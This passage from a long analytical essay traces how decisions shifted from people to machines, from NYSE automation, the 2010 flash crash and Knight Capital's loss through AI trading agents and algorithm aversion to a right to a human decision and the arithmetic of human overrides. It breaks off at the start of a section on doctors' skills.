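For most of the 20th century, every stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a specialist, a dealer who ran the auction in that stock from a fixed post on the floor. The specialist announced the best available prices, brought buyers and sellers together, and had a duty to trade with the firm's own money when there were no buyers or no sellers.

From 1976 an electronic system carried small orders to the post, but the specialist still decided how to fill them. In early 2003 the exchange automated the quote, the public announcement of the best prices. Specialists had updated it by hand, but software now did so whenever the list of waiting orders changed. Hendershott's *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* used the stock-by-stock introduction of this change to measure its effect, and found that the bid-ask spread narrowed for large companies.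 The spread is the gap between the best available buying and selling prices, and it is the main cost of trading immediately.

The larger step was the Hybrid Market, which the exchange introduced over the winter of 2006 and 2007. Automatic execution, which had previously required a special code, became the default for orders that could trade at once. The exchange risked losing business if it delayed, because under a new federal rule, Regulation NMS, other exchanges could trade past its better prices unless those prices were available automatically.

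*Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) compared trading before and after the change. Execution time fell from 10 seconds to less than one. Spreads widened, which made immediate trades more expensive, but prices became less noisy and so closer to what the available information justified.

They attribute the higher cost to adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more. A textbook model shows how this works. Let μ be the share of incoming orders that come from informed traders, and δ the amount by which the price will move once their news gets out. A dealer who charges *s* above or below the current value loses δ − *s* to each informed trader and earns *s* from everyone else. She breaks even when

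μ(δ − *s*) = (1 − μ)*s*, which gives *s* = μδ.

If the news is worth 10 cents a share and the informed share of orders rises from 10% to 15%, a market maker must charge 1.5 cents instead of 1. Fast execution can raise the informed share because informed traders reach her old prices before she can change them. Those trades also bring the news into the price sooner, so prices can become more accurate while trading becomes more expensive.

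An earlier working paper on the same change, *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, also found higher trading costs, along with less cooperation among floor traders. But it reported that short-lived price swings increased, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding of less noise. So the evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on accuracy.

When a stock's price moved too far too quickly, the exchange stopped automatic execution and returned authority to the people on the floor, who traded by auction. Just after the launch, the market was in automatic mode 98.9% of the time, according to a passage from Hendershott and Moulton's paper quoted in *Bumped in to this*, a post on a traders' forum.

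### From splitting orders to choosing trades

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a million shares of IBM. Sending the whole order at once would push up the price. In the past, the fund would have hired a floor broker to stand near the specialist's post and quietly buy small amounts through the day. Programs took over this work as trading became electronic. A simple one spreads the order evenly over the day, and another buys a fixed percentage of the trading volume. The fund still chooses which stock to buy and how many shares, while the program chooses the time, price and size of each purchase.

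Other programs choose the trade. One might offer to buy and sell the same stock at slightly different prices all day, and another might buy in one market and sell in another whenever the two prices diverge. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light coming on. In that time, a program that reacts in ten microseconds could act 25,000 times. If a human had to approve each of such a program's trades, the price would be gone before the approval came.

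An executed trade binds both sides, so these programs are at the sole stage for each trade they make. Exchanges have only a narrow power to cancel trades made at plainly mistaken prices.

Slower strategies still leave time for approval, and some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they go out. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer has determined the price, timing, quantity or any similar feature of the order, even when a human authorises it. A program that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

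Instead of approving each trade, people now set limits, such as the most a program may spend or the worst price it may accept. A trader who approves each order can refuse one for a reason nobody wrote down in advance, but a limit blocks only what somebody foresaw. Two failures showed how much can go wrong when a limit is badly chosen or missing.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, bad economic news from Europe had pushed the main American share indices down more than 4%. They then fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary that TraderPlanet quotes. The summary comes from a joint investigation by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

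The investigators traced the plunge to a single large sale. A fund company, which TraderPlanet names as Waddell & Reed, used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, puts the contracts' value at over $4 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and finished in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts by combining manual trading with programs that did consider price.

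Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-speed firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased volume without adding buyers who wanted to hold them. Under a 9% rule, if volume rises from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program raises its own sales from 4,500 to 9,000, even if the price is collapsing.

Other traders, who profit from price differences between markets, carried the fall from futures to shares. Many firms then withdrew, and buyers became scarce. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent because the only remaining offers to buy were "stub quotes", placeholders that dealers had posted at prices they never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Meanwhile, an automatic safeguard in Chicago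 had paused futures trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

The selling program did what its users had set it to do. They had decided to sell, chosen the amount and picked a rule that ignored the price. A broker selling by hand would probably have slowed down as the price fell, though human traders can also panic. The sale was not the only cause of the crash. Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit" and that buyers were already scarce by mid-afternoon. In 2015 American authorities also charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large futures orders that he meant to cancel.

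Some observers blamed the flash crash on the decline of the specialists. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* calls their absence as a market of last resort the most important lesson. Beunza and Millo's *Blended Automation* (2015), a study of the NYSE between 2003 and 2012, argues that the exchange's design, which automated trading but preserved the relationships among people on the floor, was more resilient in the crash. The evidence for this is qualitative and concerns one afternoon. A human auction on one exchange also can't stop sellers from sending their orders to another.

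### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, installed new software incorrectly, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it traded so it would stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop at that point.

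In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The fault could stay hidden until real orders arrived with the reused signal, which shows why tests can miss rare failures.

Those orders arrived on 1 August. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders no matter how many had already traded. From 212 parent orders, the router produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of others it had sold short, and it lost more than $460 million.

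People had several chances to intervene. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but the system wasn't designed as an alarm and staff generally didn't read its messages. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. While technicians looked for the fault, the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

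Knight hadn't connected the account's $2 million limit to anything that could stop an order. If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they passed the limit in less than a second. A person watching a screen could not have enforced it in time, even with a perfect display. Knight's employees kept full formal authority over the router throughout, but for 45 minutes they could do little to control it.

Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but, the SEC found, did not consider whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other systems.

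### Which control stops which failure

Regulators responded to such failures with controls that act at different points, from the firm's own computers to the whole market.

| Control | What it does | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Blocks a broker's orders before they reach an exchange | A broker's faulty program, as at Knight | A deliberate sale within the broker's limits |
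| Price bands | Prevent trades far from a stock's recent price | Absurd prices, as in 2010 | A mistake that moves prices gradually |
| Market-wide halts | Stop all share trading after a large fall in the index | A general plunge too fast for people to assess | Trouble confined to a few stocks or one firm |
| Kill function | Cancels a firm's outstanding orders at once | A malfunction that gets past the limits | Trades already made |

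The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, so the law required the right safeguards before the accident. But Knight had certified only that it had "processes" to comply, and had never considered in its reviews what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

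American price bands date from 2013. For most of the day, they keep trades in the largest companies' shares within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. They would have been less useful against Knight, because the band moves with the price and a stock could drift a long way in 45 minutes without reaching the edge.

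Trading now stops across the market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall brings another pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. In 2010, the first threshold was a 10% fall in another index, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and that year's crash stopped just short of it. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020. A halt temporarily reverses the handover by giving people time to decide what to buy or sell before the machines resume.

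European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders at every trading venue. The function works only if somebody knows when to use it. A kill function at Knight would have stopped the losses from growing, but the firm would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares. ESMA also expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

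Under ESMA's guidance on pre-trade limits, firms must have "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, and should ideally add "soft blocks" at lower thresholds, which a trader can override by a deliberate action such as re-entering the order. Any change to a hard block must involve the risk and compliance departments. The handover has therefore also moved authority between people, from the trader who once judged each order to the colleagues who approve the limits.

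Firms must also apply size limits to both parent and child orders. In Knight's accident, trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would have let nearly all of them through.

After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade limits. They found most firms had them, but their practices varied and were not always robust.

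### Two trading floors reopen

Exchanges have twice restored some human trading after suspending it during the pandemic. The NYSE announced on 18 March 2020 that it would close its floor after several people tested positive for Covid-19, and reopened it with new precautions on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). Electronic trading continued during the closure, so the closure showed what the remaining floor traders had been contributing.

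In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch compared how NYSE stocks changed after floor trading stopped on 23 March with how similar stocks unaffected by the closure changed. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of that month's general turmoil, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved together. Spreads rose and prices became less accurate, with pricing errors increasing by 2% to 6% according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots*.

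Roesch gave two reasons: people on the floor pass on information that electronic systems don't carry, and clients can give brokers some latitude in how they trade. The comparison of two partial reopenings supports the first reason. The effect was modest, though, and Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reported that the exchange had lost no significant market share while the floor was closed. The NYSE's own study credited floor traders with saving investors millions of dollars a day, but the floor also distinguishes the exchange from its competitors.

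The London Metal Exchange (LME) has a similar institution, the Ring, where dealers set benchmark metal prices by shouting offers. It closed the Ring in March 2020, switched to electronic pricing and proposed in January 2021 to make the change permanent. Brokers and major users objected, and the exchange dropped the plan, as Gulf Times' *London Metal Exchange to reopen trading floor* reported.

In September 2021, the LME returned Official Prices, which smaller buyers and sellers of physical metal use in their contracts, to the Ring. Closing Prices, which matter more to financial firms and larger metal users, stayed electronic. According to the exchange, eight of the nine Ring dealers supported the return of Official Prices. They had an obvious interest in doing so, and dealers like them had sent most of the 12 responses to the exchange's consultation. The exchange also set conditions under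 which Official Prices would return to electronic trading if trading activity changed significantly.

### AI agents with brokerage accounts

Until recently, someone had to write a trading program's rules or train it for a narrow task. A language-model agent can take an instruction in plain English, do the research and place the orders. On 27 May 2026, the American retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to dedicated trading accounts (Robinhood, 2026).

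An agent can use only the money in its account and at first could trade only shares. The customer gets a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent with a tap. Robinhood says agents will show customers an order in advance "when appropriate", but its terms allow an agent to trade without the customer's input on each order. An agent that waits for approval is at the advisory stage, and one that trades without it is at the sole stage, limited to the deposit. The customer bears the risk, and Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents.

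Other brokers, including IG Group and eToro, made similar moves. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reported that at least 50,000 Robinhood customers had shown interest. At another broker, ThinkMarkets, most people still used the connected AI for research. Adoni also described recent public contests in which most leading models lost money, traded too much, and made very different decisions when given the same instructions.

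Regulators have mostly applied existing rules. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, both hold that firms' duties don't depend on the technology they use. FINRA's *GenAI* lists agents that act "without human validation and approval" as a risk, but that does not prohibit them. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, noted that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. It advised firms to consider retesting an algorithm after retraining it, and warned that many small adjustments could add up to an untested change.

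None of these positions requires a human to approve every trade. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), saying that relying on a human in the loop for all agents' actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank was studying whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a crash.

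She was concerned that many trading agents might respond to the same event in the same way and make price swings worse. A limit on each account doesn't prevent this, because 50,000 agents can all sell at once while each stays within its own limit. Nine of the ten major brokers and platforms that Adoni examined allowed customers to connect the same model, Anthropic's Claude. The inconsistent decisions in the trading contests suggest that agents may not move together as readily as this implies, but contests held in calm conditions are weak evidence of how agents would behave in a panic. The sums are probably still small. If 50,000 customers each deposited $2,000, their agents would control $100 million, a fortieth of the futures sale that set off the 2010 crash.

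Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reported that House Democrats had asked the SEC to explain its position on agentic trading. FINRA gave its most cautious advice on 7 December. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA's suggested practices for brokerage firms include keeping detailed logs of what agents do, establishing clear authority to shut them down, and giving them no access to trading systems. That would keep a firm's agents at the advisory stage for trades. But the practices are not mandatory, and customers are already connecting their own agents.

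## What prompts a step, and whether better performance justifies it

Organisations in the five cases seldom handed over a decision simply because a test had shown that the machine was better. The table gives the main trigger for each important step, although several had more than one.

| Step towards machine authority | Main trigger |
|---|---|
| Alaska Airlines takes route advice from Flyways, 2021 | Cost of fuel and emissions |
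| Korean baseball gives the machine every ball-strike call, 2024 | Measured superiority |
| Major League Baseball lets players appeal to ABS, 2026 | Public errors |
| Platforms let classifiers remove posts | Volume |
| YouTube removes more videos without human review, 2020 | Emergency |
| Meta replaces reviewers with language models, from 2025 | Measured superiority according to Meta, cost according to insiders |
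| Tennis lets players appeal to Hawk-Eye, 2006 | Public errors |
| Tennis tournaments drop line judges, from 2020 | Emergency |
| Trading firms let programs choose trades | Speed |
| The New York Stock Exchange makes automatic execution the default, 2006–07 | Competitors' adoption |

A trigger is evidence that a machine is fit only if it is more likely to occur when the machine is fit than when it isn't. The odds of fitness should change by the factor

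P(trigger | fit) / P(trigger | unfit).

The pandemic would have sent YouTube's reviewers home however good or bad its classifiers were, so the factor is 1 and the emergency was no evidence of the classifiers' quality. Much the same is true when cost, volume or speed prompts a step. A successful trial has a high factor, provided that an unfit machine would probably have failed it.

Public errors by people such as umpires show that humans make mistakes, but not how many the machine would make in their place. Competitors' adoption is informative if they ran their own tests, but if each copied the last, ten adopters are no better evidence than one.

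An event can be a good reason to give AI more authority even if it isn't evidence that the AI is fit for it, because the event can change the alternative to using the AI. In April 2020, YouTube often had no reviewer available to check a flagged video, so its software only had to do better than leaving the video unchecked. When the emergency passed, the software again had to be judged against trained people, and YouTube brought many of them back.

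### The argument from better performance

The usual defence of a handover is that the better decision-maker should decide. Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

1. People agree on what counts as a correct decision.
2. The machine decides correctly more often than the people it would replace.
3. It will also do so in the conditions of actual use.
4. Accuracy matters more than anything else at stake in the decision.
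5. Somebody can absorb the machine's failures.
6. Somebody remains answerable for its decisions.

Research on prediction strongly supports the second premise. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasts about matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas outperformed human judges (recounted in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, *Algorithm Aversion*, 2015). *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that predictions made by a fixed rule were about 10% more accurate on average than human judgement. The rule was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people beat the rule far less often.

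Many of these rules were simple formulas, much cruder than current software. When a rule and a person predict equally well, the rule is still preferable because it is usually cheaper and faster. It is also consistent, whereas a parole officer who reaches opposite conclusions about the same file on different days must be wrong on one of them. But these studies concern predictions that later prove right or wrong, and many decisions involve more than a prediction.

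Baseball is a hard case for the first premise, because umpires and players had long used a strike zone that differed from the rulebook's. But a league can settle on a zone before it automates the calls, as the Korean league did.

The second premise is hardest to verify in content moderation, where the main evidence comes from Meta's own tests. Meta may be right, but this is a reason to demand independent evidence.

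The third premise failed at Wimbledon in 2025, when an operator switched off part of the line-calling system during a match. The best reply is to count such failures along with the mistakes the system prevents. By the rough estimates given earlier, full electronic calling prevents about 1.8 more wrong calls per match than challenges do, or more than 200 over the 127 matches of a men's singles draw. The system missed three calls in the game that caused the scandal. Even if the estimate is several times too high, it still prevents far more wrong calls over a draw than it missed in that game.

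Baseball also casts doubt on the fourth premise, because players value catchers' skill at framing pitches. A supporter of full automation could answer that framing exploits umpires' mistakes at batters' expense. But in one poll, Triple-A players and staff overwhelmingly wanted a human to make the first call, so most of the batters polled must have wanted this too.

Knight Capital's $460 million loss shows why the fifth premise matters. Let *e* be the error rate and *c* the average cost of an error, for the machine (M) and the human (H). The machine does less damage on average only if

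*e*<sub>M</sub>*c*<sub>M</sub> < *e*<sub>H</sub>*c*<sub>H</sub>.

A program that makes half as many errors as a trader is still worse if each of its errors costs more than twice as much. Firms can reduce the cost of each program error (*c*<sub>M</sub>) with limits that automatically block orders.

Airline dispatch tests the last premise, because software cannot take on the dispatcher's share of legal responsibility for a flight. Lawmakers could make the airline solely responsible. Someone would then still be liable for mistakes, but the decision would no longer involve a person with strong reasons of her own to refuse a doubtful flight.

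Even if all six premises hold, they don't show how far the handover should go. The argument compares a machine alone with a human alone, but the advisory, backup and primary stages all use both. In tennis, for example, the machine was more accurate than line judges long before it replaced them, and the challenge system used it to correct some of their mistakes.

### Different kinds of stall

A handover may stall because one of the premises fails or because the next step offers too little benefit. It helps to ask whether a perfectly accurate machine would end the stall.

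| Obstacle | Example | Would perfect accuracy remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about performance | Tracking on clay at Roland Garros | Yes, once a credible test had shown it |
| Disagreement over the standard | The strike zone in baseball's trials | No, people would still have to choose a zone |
| Other values or interests | Framing in baseball, training officials in France | No |
| Law and liability | Dispatch releases, complaints to large platforms in the EU | No, but it would strengthen the case for new rules |
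| Too little to gain | Airline dispatch | No, if good advice already brings most of the benefit |

One handover can face several obstacles, as Roland Garros does, so removing one of them may not be enough to end the stall.

People may also say a machine isn't ready when they object to something else, such as losing their jobs. One way to find out is to ask them in advance what test result would change their minds. If no result would, more testing won't end the stall.

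### Why people reject a better forecaster

People sometimes refuse to use a machine even after watching it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in five studies of 206 to 1,036 people each. Participants predicted either how successful business students had been or how American states ranked by departing airline passengers. Some first saw a statistical model's results, some a human's, some both and some neither. All then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their cash bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

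Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's when predicting for students, and 90% to 97% more when predicting for states. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 610 saw the model do better, yet the group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model make mistakes made people less willing to choose it, while seeing a human make larger mistakes had no significant effect on their willingness to choose the human. Among only the people who saw the model do better, the drop in willingness to choose it was still clear in three of the four studies that varied what people saw. In the fourth, the drop could have been due to chance.

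The same three researchers then looked for a remedy. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 school pupils in a maths test. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts outright.

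The size of the adjustment people could make to a model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by ten percentiles, 71% by five and 68% by two. People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used it. Freer overrides can cancel this gain in accuracy. In a separate experiment on airline passengers, people who could replace half the forecasts chose the model readily but ended up about as inaccurate as people who couldn't change it at all.

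Later work broadly supports the main finding. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated it and found that letting people influence an algorithm's design increased acceptance much less than letting them change its results. Another replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, only partly confirmed the original findings and raised concerns about reproducibility.

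If the difference between design and results also holds in real institutions, the step from the primary to the sole stage should meet particular resistance, because people would no longer be able to change individual decisions.

Almost as many people accepted the forecasts when they could adjust them by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, even though a two-percentile change can barely improve a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5. An organisation could therefore gain acceptance by offering an override that changes almost nothing, so acceptance is poor evidence that people have effective authority.

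Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often trust algorithms more than other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from earlier participants. The researchers measured its influence as

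weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies also favoured the model if they had not seen it perform. People seem to start with some faith in an algorithm and lose it when they see it make mistakes. They also overrate themselves, and participants' preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. National-security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.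 This is a concern for handovers because experts often help decide whether a machine should replace them.

Recent meta-analyses suggest that acceptance of AI depends heavily on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) drew on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, it found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as in forecasting sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that resistance is changing rapidly and is often a product of how researchers study it.

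Many of these experiments asked people to choose a tool or an adviser for themselves. A benefits claimant has no such choice, which raises the question of whether she has a right to have a human decide her case.

### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that an algorithm's risk score could not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community.

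Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that people design and train every such system, so the right means little unless it requires a human to act after the machine has judged a particular person. On this reading, Article 22 permits the primary stage if there is meaningful review, but forbids the sole stage.

Huq rejects four possible grounds for a right to a human decision. Machines are often more accurate. Being heard by a person may matter to someone's dignity, but a hurried official who sizes up a welfare claimant can be more humiliating than a computer. Some people object that machines judge individuals by general patterns and give no reasons, but officials also generalise and often give no reasons. Finally, automation may concentrate power in governments and companies, but scattered individuals with a right to appeal are unlikely to prevent that.

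Catherine Taylor's case is the hardest for Huq. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was found only because a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that a right of appeal would also help people whose claims the machine had correctly refused, and that wealthier or better-informed people may be more likely to appeal.

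Whether appeals reduce errors depends on who appeals and how good the reviewers are. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 10% of the others do, reviewers receive 200 good appeals and 950 bad ones. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time correct 160 mistakes but make 190 new ones, so total errors rise from 500 to 530. If they are right 90% of the time, errors fall to 415. In general, review reduces the number of errors when

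*rG* > (1 − *r*)*B*,

where *r* is the reviewers' accuracy, *G* the number of good appeals and *B* the number of bad ones. In this example, *r* must exceed about 83%.

Huq cites evidence that human corrections often do harm. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk assessments less accurate. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. The sentencing example is weaker evidence, because sentences can be consistent and still too harsh.

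But some errors do more harm than others, so counting them isn't enough. If wrongly refusing housing does twice as much harm as wrongly granting it, the 80% accurate reviewers do more good than harm, even though they increase the number of errors. Huq rightly notes that a wrongly granted benefit may leave less for someone in need, so the weight given to each kind of error has to reflect that too.

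Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly that human failings don't by themselves justify automation, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, and would keep machines away from decisions that have ethical components or lack enough data. He was writing about software that finds patterns in past cases. Language models can now apply a written policy and explain the result, so more decisions can technically be automated. But being able to discuss a moral question doesn't give a system the standing to settle it for other people.

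The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may eventually demand automated ones. But the preference for human decisions can still be strong enough to reverse a successful handover. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over the decisions found such pipes far less often.

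A formal right to a human decision may also deliver very little. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to recommend rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, which a human referee would review and sign. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Every claimant would receive a decision signed by a human, but a referee working at that speed could hardly read a hearing transcript, let alone weigh it.

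Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which would require sound training data and respect for due process, privacy and equality. This could help far more people than individual appeals, since one repair to the system benefits everyone it judges. But it would not help a claimant like Taylor if the system that misjudged her was otherwise good. She would benefit from a narrower right to appeal to a human when the machine has relied on false information about a person, such as somebody else's criminal record. Reviewers can check that information against documents, so they should be much more accurate than officials who must predict how a person will behave.

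## What a human overseer still contributes

A human's power to override the machine does not guarantee that the primary stage is safe, although organisations often cite it as the reason. A bank might defend automatic freezes on the grounds that a clerk can lift any of them, but the clerk may not notice a mistaken freeze and may lift one that was justified.

### When overrides add errors

Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. Then

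final error rate = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The first term covers the mistakes she misses, and the second covers the ones she makes.

An overseer who catches most of a machine's errors can still make the results worse. Suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time, and the overseer corrects 80% of its errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the machine makes 100 errors. The overseer corrects 80 of them but spoils 99 of the 9,900 correct decisions. That leaves 119 errors, so her oversight raises the error rate from 1% to 1.19%.

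She reduces the number of errors only if

*f* < *pc* / (1 − *p*).

In this example the limit is about 0.81%. It tightens quickly as the machine improves, even if she keeps catching 80% of its errors.

| Machine's error rate | Highest *f* at which she breaks even | Correct decisions she can afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 1 in 11 |
| 1% | 0.81% | 1 in 124 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 1 in 1,249 |

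In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, only 80 of 179 are. An organisation can estimate this share by asking independent experts to recheck a sample of overrides.

If an uncaught machine error does ten times as much damage as a wrong override, the limit on *f* rises tenfold, to about 8%. A person who watches for rare disasters can therefore be worth having even if she increases the total number of errors.

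### Why people catch fewer errors as machines improve

The table holds *c* at 80%, but it probably falls as the machine gets better. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mainly on industrial plants that ran automatically while an operator watched. Designers automate a process because the machine controls it better than the operator does, and then they ask the operator to check the machine, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

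Overseers also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An overseer who meets one mistake in a thousand decisions has much less reason to stay alert than one who meets one in ten. Alarms help, but somebody must notice when they break. Making operators keep a log helps less than it seems, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

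Operators also lose skills they don't use. After months of watching, they have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Operators at manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running the process themselves, and that their successors would never acquire them.

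Her remedies included a period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and machines that fail obviously. Wimbledon's line-calling system did not fail obviously, because it was silent both when it was switched off and when every ball was in. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

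Automation bias lowers *c* further. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Experts are susceptible too, and training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of a system's output don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

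*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a more capable system is harder to supervise, because people trust an accurate system more and so notice fewer of its failures. The final result can still improve. If the system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while the share of errors the overseer catches falls from 80% to 40%, she misses 6 errors in 10,000 decisions instead of 20. But she also corrects only 4 errors instead of 80, so her own mistakes are more likely to outweigh her corrections.

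### Whether doctors lose skill

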